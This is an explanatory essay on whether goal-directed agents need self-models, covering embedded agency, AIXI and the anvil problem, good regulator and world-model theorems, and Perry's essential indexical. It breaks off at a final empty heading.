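# Self-models in agents: whether acting towards a goal requires one, and what happens when it goes out of date

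## Self-models and agents that are part of their world

A self-model is any part of an agent that represents the agent itself and can inform its predictions or plans. It may record where the agent is, what its body can do, what it is good at, or what it is about to choose. A person deciding whether to cross a road before a car arrives, for example, needs an estimate of her own walking speed as well as the car's. It is an open question whether an artificial agent needs a self-model to act towards a goal. A related practical question is what happens when an agent changes but keeps planning with a self-model that is no longer accurate.

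### Agents, policies and plans

*2.1 Agents and Environments*, from a standard textbook (artint.info), defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, such as a dog, a lamp or a corporation. One example is a program that keeps a household supplied with toilet paper. Each day the program receives two observations (or percepts), the current price and the amount in stock, and its action is the number of rolls to order. The shops, the courier and the people who use the paper are all part of the environment.

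The program's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its history of actions and observations. Under the policy the textbook gives, the program stocks up when paper is cheap. If the price has fallen below 90% of its 20-day average and the cupboard holds fewer than 60 rolls, it orders 48. Otherwise, it orders a dozen when fewer than 12 rolls are left, and nothing when there are more.

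That rule does not look ahead. A planner uses an environment model, which predicts what the planner will observe given what it does, to compare the futures that different actions lead to. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes the usual procedure for AI agents, which is to propose candidate actions, predict their consequences with the model, and select the sequence with the best expected long-term progress. A planning version of the shopping program might predict that buying four dozen rolls today would leave no cupboard space for Friday's sale, and so wait.

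The formal version keeps agent and environment apart. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write $a_t$ for the action at time $t$ and $e_t$ for the percept, which includes a reward $r_t$. The environment $\nu$ gives the probability of a run of percepts for any run of actions, and the policy $\pi$ does the reverse. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect up to some final time $m$, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value:

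$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\cdots+r_m\,\right],\qquad \pi^{*}_{\nu}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over every history that could unfold. If $h_t$ stands for everything that happened before time $t$, a whole history has the probability

$$\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\nu(e_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

so each step contributes two factors, one for the agent and one for the world. This looks like harmless bookkeeping, but it already contains the assumption that the agent is not itself one of the things $\nu$ describes.

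### Dualistic and embedded agents

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents of this sort dualistic. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

The standard dualistic agent in theoretical work is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At time $k$ it chooses

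$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. When run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input, it outputs the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler environments count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maximisations average over what the environment might return and pick the best action at each step. AIXI therefore plans over every computable environment at once, and no computer could run it. The programs in the sum only take the actions as inputs, and none of them produces the actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist whose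 policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. Its hypotheses therefore have no proper place for an anvil that falls on the machine running it (the "anvil problem").

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Emmy, an embedded agent, with Alexei. Emmy is a robot inside the environment she is trying to change, with no controller and screen to separate her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These features depend on one another. For instance, Emmy can modify herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which make it less clear where her own actions end.

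*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised this complaint before it had its current name. It pointed out that real agents depend on their environments for resources and can be spied on, manipulated and damaged by them, and it discussed a proposal for "self-modeling agents". Orseau and Ring had gone further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replaced the environment with a "universe" that also contains the agent's policy, so their agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

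### Where the self enters the problems of embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties into four clusters, which they regard as aspects of one problem. Self-representation has a different job in each.

Decision theory studies how to choose. It normally assumes a function from actions to outcomes, so an agent can evaluate each action and pick the best. An embedded agent isn't given such a function, because its choice is part of the world it is reasoning about. If it can predict what it will do, it has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. If the agent is a robot and a second robot is running the same code, it is unclear whether the agent should treat its decision as controlling one robot or both. The self-knowledge involved in these problems is knowledge of the agent's present choice.

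Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded world-models" for the problems that arise when an agent has to fit a model of the world into itself, though it is much smaller than the world. A fully detailed model would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent. The agent therefore can't include the true world in its set of hypotheses, and it loses many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning, which depend on that set containing at least a "grain of truth". The agent must also find itself in its own model by connecting what it knows from the inside with a physical object it could describe from the outside. Demski and Garrabrant call learning such models "naturalized induction".

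Robust delegation concerns an agent that relies on something more capable to pursue its goals, such as a tool, a successor, or the same agent after years of learning. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between these cases, since an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment. In their example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not her individual steps, and trusts her later self with the rest. A self-model used for this kind of delegation has to let the agent trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

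The problem of subsystem alignment arises because an agent's parts may work towards different ends. A system that builds houses might set up a sub-agent whose only goal is to build the stairs. A self-model that described this system as a single thing with one goal would therefore be wrong, even if every component worked as designed.

### Five parts of a self-model

The term "self-model" is too coarse for asking what an agent needs, because it covers at least five kinds of knowledge and an agent can have some without the others.

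*Which thing in the world am I?* For a robot, the answer may be a position on a map. The shopping program may have to tell itself apart from a copy on another phone in the same household, whose orders also end up in the cupboard. For a language model, even the kind of thing that "I" refers to is unsettled. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, list five candidates: the trained parameters, the process now running, the model family, the goal, or the preferences. They trained versions of five openly downloadable models on each answer, then told each version about an identical deployment elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was itself. The original models said yes in under 1% of responses. Versions trained to identify with their parameters said yes in 70%, those trained to identify with their goal in 80%, and those trained to identify with the running process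 in none. These figures show that a model can learn quite different answers, but they aren't evidence for any of the five, because the definitions behind the training texts largely determine the replies.

Part of a self-model predicts what the agent's body and tools will do. An agent that orders twelve rolls may not receive twelve, because the shop may have run out or the price may have changed. A robot told to travel east at one metre per second will move at roughly that speed in roughly that direction. The textbook divides an agent into a body and a controller, and the controller has to predict the body along with the rest of the environment. Whether these predictions belong to a self-model or an environment model therefore depends partly on where one draws the edge of the agent.

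Predicting a choice can matter even while the agent is still making it. An agent that can read its own program may be able to deduce what it will choose before it has finished deliberating, and an agent surrounded by others like itself may learn something about them from its own choice.

*What will I choose later?* Whether the shopping program should buy today depends on whether it will actually buy on Friday. If it will be following a different rule by then, today's plan is based on a false assumption.

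*What am I able and inclined to do?* This part of a self-model covers standing facts about the agent rather than any single choice. For example, the program might misread the prices of multipacks or over-order whenever it sees a discount. Engineers who write about self-models for language-model agents mostly mean this part. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists a self-model among seven components of an agent's world model and rates current agents' self-models as fragmentary. It defines a self-model as capabilities, knowledge boundaries and uncertainty, which do not include a forecast of what the agent will choose.

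### Consulted, implicit and ascribed

In the plainest case, an agent's self-model is stored as a separate record that its planner consults. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes an architecture in which this record has eleven entries, including identity, goals, competence estimates, available tools and the agent's own history. The agent queries the record before acting and updates it afterwards, using only evidence whose origin it can trace. An engineer could read such a record and find a mistake in it.

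Other self-models are implicit in the design. The shopping rule that reorders at a dozen rolls contains no reference to the program, but whoever chose the threshold presumably knew how long the program's orders take to arrive. AIXI's formula also has an implicit self-model, because maximising at every later step assumes that the agent will still be there and still maximising the same sum. No observation can revise that assumption.

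Learning can produce something similar. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next, to predict a signal that actions partly drove. Ye reports that the network could allow for the actions in its predictions without storing them in readable form. After a burst of action ended, a simple readout of the internal state detected "recently acting" only 12.3% of the time, even though the training had explicitly pushed the network to keep that information. In a related experiment, a classifier could tell whether the network was acting at that moment with 95.3% accuracy. The low detection rate may therefore owe as much to forgetting as to the lack of a self-representation, and the evidence comes from one very small network. Still, a system can evidently use a fact about itself without holding it where a planner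 could look it up.

The last possibility is that the model belongs to an observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, assign to each internal state of a system a set of environment states that the system "believes" possible. The assignment counts as valid if those sets change with incoming observations as a reasoner's beliefs would. This account gives a detective a rich model and a doorstop a trivial one, because the doorstop has only one internal state and its "beliefs" never change. Such models are easy to ascribe, and several can fit one system. *Formalising the Intentional Stance 2* (2025) treats interpreting something as an agent as optional, and in *Agents and Devices* (2018) whether to do so depends on what the observer already knows. Virgo and colleagues also note that the model they ascribe is of the environment even when the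 system is regulating its own internal state. A theorem that entitles an observer to ascribe a model therefore does not establish a self-model, let alone one that the agent consults. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, raise a related worry that control theorists and cognitive scientists may not mean the same mathematical object by "internal model".

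### What "required" can mean

Claims that an agent needs a self-model also vary in strength. The strongest is that no agent without one ever reaches its goal, and one working counterexample is enough to refute it.

A weaker claim is that no agent acts optimally without the self-model, where acting optimally means attaining the highest value $V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu$ that the environment allows. A shopping program could keep the cupboard full for years and still not be optimal, because it overpays a little each month.

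Or the claim may be about a single agent that has to do well across many goals and environments, including some its designer never considered. A rule tuned to one household's toilet paper is very little evidence about such an agent.

Finally, only a particular kind of planner may need a self-model. An agent that plans by simulating its own future actions may need to represent those actions in its model, even if an agent that follows a fixed rule behaves identically without doing so. This claim is about mechanism, so we can't test it just by observing what the agent achieves.

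An agent can also be goal-directed and still fail. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid may miss its target and still be acting sensibly given a mistaken map. Similarly, an agent that overestimates its own reach and drops a cup was still trying to pick it up, so a failure caused by a bad self-model is no evidence that the agent had no goal.

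Combining the five parts of a self-model with the four meanings of "required" gives twenty questions, which can have different answers. A robot that reaches a charging point with no record of its own position would show that some success is possible without that part, but it would not answer the other nineteen questions.

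## Acting towards goals without a self-model

A thermostat reaches its goal by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. It does this without any record of where it hangs, what it will do in an hour or how powerful the boiler is.

A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* cannot steer towards food, so it alternates straight runs with tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so runs towards food last longer and the bacterium drifts in that direction. It only has to store a chemical trace of the recent concentration. The mechanism does depend on one fact about the bacterium, that it is moving, because a stationary cell could not use a rise in concentration to work out which way to go.

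The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of toy vehicles to show how little machinery purposeful-looking behaviour needs. One has a light sensor and a driven wheel on each side, with each sensor wired to the opposite wheel so that brighter light makes that wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns left and heads for the lamp. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side instead, the vehicle turns away. Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's vehicles among many systems from artificial life that apparently do their tasks without an internal model.

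Rodney Brooks built real robots on similar lines. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he divided the robot into independent "activity producers" that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through perception and action. One might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The usual design instead has one module describe the world and pass the description to another that plans. Brooks reported that a series of robots built his way worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, attribute to him the view that the world is its own best model, which means that a robot doesn't need to remember a wall it can look at.

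Brooks accepted some forms of representation, despite his title. A later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply to critics who thought he had banned all of them. He allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals. His robots are therefore good evidence that an agent can act without a central self-model that a planner consults, but weaker evidence that it can act without any internal trace of itself. The vehicle with two wires is a clearer counterexample because it has nowhere to store any of the five parts of a self-model. If heading for a lamp counts as reaching a goal, an agent can reach some goals without a self-model.

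### Definitions of a goal that include a self

One objection is that the vehicle has no goal. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, classify movement towards light as a mere reflex and reserve intentionality for systems with representations. A cued representation is prompted by something present, as when a chicken sees a hawk-shaped silhouette and takes it for a hawk. A detached representation needs no such prompt, as when a rat represents the location of food at the far end of a maze. An animal with a coherent system of detached representations has what they call an inner world, in which it can try out actions without the risks of trial and error. To plan, it must represent a starting situation, a goal and a partly ordered set of its own actions leading from the first to the second, and it must know where it is now in order to begin.

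Their highest level adds detached self-awareness, the ability to represent oneself in circumstances other than the present. Someone who expects to lose her job and considers how she would cope is using it. Brinck and Gärdenfors think planning for future needs depends on this ability. A hungry ape can plan how to get food now, but only an agent that can represent being cold next winter will plan a shelter in summer. On the evidence available in 1999, they thought humans were the only animals that planned this way.

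Squirrels are an awkward case for the view that planning requires a detached self-model, because they store food for the winter. Brinck and Gärdenfors reply that a squirrel doesn't represent the goal, so its hoarding is instinct, not planning. That may be right, but the hoarding still feeds the squirrel through the winter, so their account leaves open whether an agent needs a self-model to get the same result. The distinction should matter more when circumstances change. A person who stores food because she expects to be hungry can stop when she learns that she will spend the winter somewhere else, but a squirrel acting on instinct has no obvious way to use such news.

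Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goals and agency also counts self-awareness among the traits that make a system goal-directed, though as a matter of degree. A 2026 proposal ties the two more closely by defining goals in terms of the self-model. An embedded agent models itself and its interactions with the world, and its goals are the events in this model that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. On this definition, a system with no self-model has no goals, so the vehicle is not a counterexample. But the definition seems too broad. Someone who walks to work every day can predict that her shoes will wear out, and that they would last if she stayed at home. Her shoes are likely to wear out only because she walks, but wearing them out is not her goal.

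A definition of goal-directedness can also involve a self without requiring a self-model. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from how living things maintain themselves. A heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body depends on the pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body. They see a similar pattern in habits, which strengthen the nerves and muscles that support them. A single habit is not enough to make a subject, but a network of interdependent habits can have conditions for its own survival. Goal-directed behaviour must then begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and end in a way that makes sense, which includes giving up. A thermostat arguably does all of this crudely, but it would fail their test, regardless of whether it represents itself, because its switching does nothing to keep it in existence.

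We cannot choose between these definitions by experiment. Several theorems address the more tractable question of what a system must represent to achieve a given result.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known theorem on this question comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) stated that any regulator "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. They concluded from this that making a model is necessary, and that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment.

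In their set-up the system is in some state $S$, the regulator responds with $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so it minimises the entropy

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a heating controller tosses a coin on cold days between a setting that gives 20 °C and one that gives 22 °C. It would do better to pick either one and stick to it, because the temperature it picks becomes more common and the entropy falls. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, sets out how the rest of the proof follows. Once the system's state is given, an optimal regulator never leaves the outcome to chance. The only coin tosses left are those that make no difference, such as a choice between two radiators that would both bring the room to 20 °C. Conant and Ashby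 treat these as unnecessary complexity. Without them $R$ is a function of $S$, and this function is what they call a model.

Conant and Ashby's proof therefore doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title. The theorem doesn't cover a controller that regulates perfectly by tossing a coin to choose between two equally good radiators. It also uses "model" in a very weak sense. *good regulator theorem* (2021) compares Conant and Ashby's model to a policy in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. Such a model maps each state to the best action but cannot predict which state would follow any other action. As Richens and colleagues note, it could even assign the same action to every state. Every regulator that the theorem covers is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then responds, but Wentworth points out that the regulator itself need not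 work out the state. A commenter on Wentworth's post reports that the mathematician John Baez also doubted that Conant and Ashby's paper proves its claim, and complains that people had cited it 1,317 times regardless.

Wentworth's repair is a fairly general condition under which any optimal minimal regulator must construct a model internally. Some extra condition is necessary because a regulator with one fixed job can discard all information about the system except which response is needed, and what remains may be nothing like a model.

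Control theorists have their own version of the idea, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. In cruise control, for example, if the throttle depends only on the gap between the target speed and the actual speed, the car settles slightly below the target on a long hill, because without a gap the throttle would close. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which keeps a running total of past gaps and so holds the throttle open after the gap has closed. Once the gap is zero, the integrator's output stays constant, as does the pull of the hill. In that sense the controller contains a model of the disturbance it has to cancel, but it has no model of itself.

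### Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues avoid the restriction to the simplest regulators by redefining a model as a set of beliefs that an observer ascribes to the regulator. A small example shows how these beliefs follow from successful regulation.

Let $x$ be the agent's internal state and $y$ the state of its environment. The internal state determines the action $r(x)$. The environment moves to a new state $y'$ and returns a sensor reading $s$, and the agent's state becomes $u(x,s)$. For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 23 °C or more, and on when it reads 21 °C or less.

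The observer chooses a good set $G$, which contains every pair $(x,y)$ that counts as success. For the thermostat, $G$ contains every pair with a room temperature from 19 to 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in $R$ never leaves it. The pairs (on, 21), (on, 22), (off, 23) and (off, 22) form such a regulating set for the thermostat, because the system cycles through them for ever.

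The belief map then assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that accompany it in $R$:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 21 or 22 °C, and when it is off, at 22 or 23 °C. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the thermostat can forget information. A reasoner who knows that the room is at 21 or 22 °C and that the heating is on can infer that it will next be at 22 or 23 °C. If she then reads 23 °C, she knows the exact temperature. At the same reading, the thermostat switches off and "believes" 22 or 23 °C, which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting, requiring only that the updated belief include everything the reasoner would still consider possible.

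The theorem states that a set $R$ is a regulating set for $G$ exactly when the beliefs it defines update consistently, are non-empty for at least one state of the agent, and never include an environment state in which the agent would be failing. The proof is short because $R$ is a list of pairs and $\psi$ contains the same pairs grouped by the agent's state.

The drawback of this generality is that the beliefs depend on the observer's choice of $R$. An observer who chooses the largest regulating set for the same thermostat would ascribe to it, when it is on, the belief that the room is anywhere from 19 to 24 °C. The belief ascribed to the doorstop from the previous section is always the whole of $R$. Conant and Ashby concluded that it is pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion for their own theorem, because knowing that someone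 could ascribe beliefs to a doorstop does not help an engineer who wants one. They place many systems of interest between a doorstop and a detective, and note that such cases are common in artificial life.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that agents that can pursue many goals need a world model, which they define as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This requirement is more demanding because the estimate has to be close to the truth, whereas the beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' account do not.

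The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent chooses each action based on its goal and the history so far, without randomising. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or alternatives between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

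The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and an outsider wants to find this probability by giving the robot goals. She asks it to push the door on ten separate visits and to bet that it will open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these bets. The chance of at most six openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so an optimal robot bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or less and on "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7 or more. The switch happens at the median number of openings, 7, and dividing by the ten visits gives 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition table.

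An agent that sometimes fails may switch a little early or late. If $p$ is the true transition probability, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With the sticky door and goals of up to 100 sub-goals, the limit on the error is about 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The error can be large relative to the probability of a rare event, so the agent may know very little about such events. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the limit useless, but their average error was low and fell as they mastered longer goals.

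The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action. A robot with one attempt to get through the door only has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It can choose perfectly without knowing the figure of 0.7, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to the two-wire vehicle, because it has one fixed goal and so cannot be offered a bet.

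The result's relevance to ordinary competence is debatable. Few agents have to bet on whether a door will open more than seven times in ten, and an agent that is good at such bets has to know the odds almost by definition. Richens and colleagues partly answer this worry by noting that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work. They also stress that the policy contains the information but may not use it to plan. In terms of the earlier distinction, the world model is at least implicit, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent consults it.

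*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent that randomises its choices still reveals the transition probabilities, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half the method fails, because the agent can toss a fair coin for every bet and still succeed half as often as the best agent would.

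The result also extends to environments that the agent cannot fully see, even if every state looks the same. An agent that cannot tell where it is can still wander at random until it happens to push the right door, and with no time limit this is as good as any other strategy. The only choice that requires intelligence is the initial bet, for which the agent needs to know the odds. It can achieve its goal without ever finding out. As Cifuentes observes, the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than the true state, and it might fail if delay carried a penalty.

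Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The agent might choose between seeing the door open several times in a row and seeing it stay shut once. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row (0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. Those two choices alone place the probability between about 0.68 and 0.73.

### Where the self falls in these theorems

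All of these results concern a model of the environment. Whether any of it is also a self-model depends on what the environment includes.

The model includes the effects of the agent's own actuators. When a robot's action is a command to its motors, $P_{ss'}(a)$ gives the probability that the command succeeds, taking into account the chance that the gripper slips. The beliefs ascribed to the thermostat likewise change on the assumption that its heating warms the room. If the state includes the robot's position or battery level, the model also covers how those change. So an agent that satisfies Richens and colleagues' conditions must have some information about what its body can do.

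This information may not be separate from information about the world. Suppose a gripper closes firmly on 90% of commands, and a firmly gripped cup comes off the table 80% of the time. If the state records only whether the cup is on the table, the transition probability is 0.72. It would also be 0.72 if the gripper closed firmly 80% of the time and a firmly gripped cup came off the table 90% of the time. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing how reliable its gripper is. It would need the separate figures only if the state also recorded whether the grip was firm.

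The model does not include the agent's own policy. Two optimal robots might differ only in how they break ties, so that one goes left around a table and the other goes right. The same transition model comes out of both, because it gives the consequences of going left and of going right but not which the robot will do. Richens and colleagues' procedure does use the policy, but an outsider queries it, not the agent. These theorems leave open whether an agent benefits from predicting its own choices.

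This conclusion changes if the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment elsewhere. Virgo and colleagues list where to draw it among the choices an observer has to make, and a robot that fetches cups has several plausible boundaries.

| Where the agent ends | Example of an action | What the environment includes |
|---|---|---|
| At the fingertips | Grip with a given force | The cup |
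| At the motor commands | "Close the gripper" | The cup, gripper and arm |
| At the planner | "Fetch the cup" | The cup, gripper, arm and the robot's grasping routine |

If the boundary between agent and environment is at the robot's fingertips, the theorem implies nothing about the robot's body. If the boundary is at the motor commands, the theorem implies a model that covers the body. If it is at the planner, the grasping routine becomes part of the environment, though most people would call it part of the robot's own policy. A planner good enough to meet the theorem's conditions must have information about how that routine behaves. The boundary could move further in, but some part of the robot still has to choose the action, and the model never covers that part.

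Richens and colleagues make two assumptions that limit their theorem wherever the boundary between the agent and its environment is drawn, and Cifuentes keeps both. The first is that transition probabilities never change. A gripper that works loose over a year violates this assumption unless the state of the environment records the wear. The second is that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the state records the wear, this assumption fails, because a worn gripper does not become new again without repair. The theorem therefore does not apply to a robot that can permanently damage itself.

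## Knowing which part of the world one is

A robot that can permanently damage itself has a practical reason to know which object in the world it is. A map does not settle this, however detailed. Suppose twelve identical robots work in a warehouse, and an overhead camera sends all of them the same live map. The map shows that the robot in aisle four is about to hit a shelf, and only that robot should brake.

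### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gave the best-known human example. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap of the counter. Eventually he realised the torn bag was in his own cart, and stopped to rearrange it.

John Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, and he was right. It is hard to state what changed without using the word "I". The belief that John Perry was making a mess doesn't explain why he stopped, unless he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry points out that the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would explain it equally well if he had believed that he was de Gaulle. Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "here", whose reference depends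 on who uses them, when and where. Perry calls an indexical essential if replacing it destroys the explanation of what someone did.

A belief about the right person isn't enough either. Perry imagines seeing a man with a leaking bag in a mirror at the end of the aisle and failing to recognise himself. He could point and truthfully say "he is making a mess", and would then walk faster to catch the man. Similarly, two lost campers could agree about every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

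David Lewis made a related point in the same year. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that a third-person description could contain. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis argued that each might still not know which god he is, perhaps because each sees every part of the world equally well. Suppose that people below are starving and both gods want to help. Both know that the god on the tallest mountain should throw something, but neither knows whether he is that god.

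Lewis concluded that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Perry instead distinguished what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Everyone who has thought "I am making a mess" in a supermarket was in the same state and could be expected to check the cart, though each believed something about a different person. These states also need updating. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who woke after twenty years still believing he was a young man. His self-model had once been accurate but was now out of date.

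### Whether action needs a first-person belief

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected this line of argument in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*. They argue, in part, that Perry's examples don't show that "I" is special. Someone who wants to meet Mark Twain won't cross the room to Samuel Clemens unless she knows he is Twain. Replacing one name with the other makes the explanation of her behaviour fail, but nobody concludes that "Mark Twain" is an essential indexical.

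They also argue that an agent could act on third-person beliefs alone. In the warehouse, every robot might conclude that Robot 7 should brake and compare this conclusion with an inventory of the actions it can perform. Only Robot 7's inventory contains "Robot 7 brakes", so only Robot 7 brakes. The robots behave differently because they have different abilities, and none needs a belief containing "I".

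Other philosophers had similar doubts. Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revised version of a 1990 article, denies that an agent generally has to take account of the relation between an indexical and its referent, or that the relations an agent does have to take account of are generally of this kind. Someone reaching for a cup, for instance, must allow for its distance, which the word "that" does not specify. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that if thinking is a form of computation, there are no indexical thoughts.

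Perry's original paper contains a reply to the comparison with Mark Twain. The Twain puzzle is about one person who doesn't know that two names belong to the same man, whereas Perry's can arise between two people who know all the relevant names. He and another shopper may both believe that John Perry is making a mess, and both want it to stop, but only Perry has a reason to look in his own cart. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintained that there are, at least in the sense he had meant in 1979.

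The inventory account is harder to dismiss, because it explains why the two shoppers act differently. But something in Robot 7 still has to connect the phrase "Robot 7 brakes" to its own wheels. If a technician swaps the identity chips of Robots 7 and 8, Robot 8 will brake whenever Robot 7 is in danger. It seems to me less important whether we call this connection a belief or wiring than whether the robot can discover that the connection is wrong.

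### When wiring is enough

An agent's wiring is often enough for it to act without knowing which part of the world it is. If pressure on a robot's bumper cuts the power to its wheels, the robot stops when it touches a shelf. It needs no name for itself because the bumper only carries information about the robot it is attached to. Perry accepted a version of this in a 1986 essay about the inhabitants of "Z-land", who have never left home or heard of anywhere else. When they see rain, they take an umbrella without having to think about where it is raining, because the rain they see always falls where they would get wet.

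This works as long as the channel carries information about only one thing. But the trail of sugar, the mirrors and the overhead camera present facts about the agent in the same form as facts about everyone else. To use them, an agent needs a link between some item on the map and its own inputs and outputs. A designer can still fix that link in advance, as Hutter did for AIXI.

### The anvil problem

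AIXI assumes that its percepts are the output of whichever program is its environment, and no evidence can change this assumption. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, calls this assumption a "bridge axiom". He presents his own criticisms and those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as an argument with an imaginary defender of AIXI.

Suppose that AIXI runs on a physical computer with a camera and a robot arm, which is holding an anvil above the computer. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses predict that the picture will go black if it lets go, and others predict that the arm will stop responding. But none of them can represent the anvil interfering with how AIXI chooses its later actions, because the programs receive those actions from outside. Bensinger suggests that if AIXI has learned that a dirty lens spoils the picture, it might even expect to see better after smashing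 the camera.

A commenter on Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) tried to show that AIXI could learn about its own hardware anyway. AIXI might find a program that simulates a robot very like itself, including the waste heat from its processor. On the usual reading of the formula, however, the simulation takes the robot's next action from AIXI instead of computing it, and sets the voltage on the simulated output wire to match. Even if a laser cut the simulated robot in half between its input and output wires, the right voltages would still appear on the output wire. Another comment in the same discussion argues that such an agent would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its learning code.

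Soares himself was concerned with self-modification. His example is AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. If its output goes only to its motors, AIXItl cannot deliberately rewrite its program. An engineer could connect the output to the program's source code, but then the first action might turn the agent into something else. The theorems about AIXItl would not apply to the new agent, which might not have an environment model.

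### Why more learning may not help

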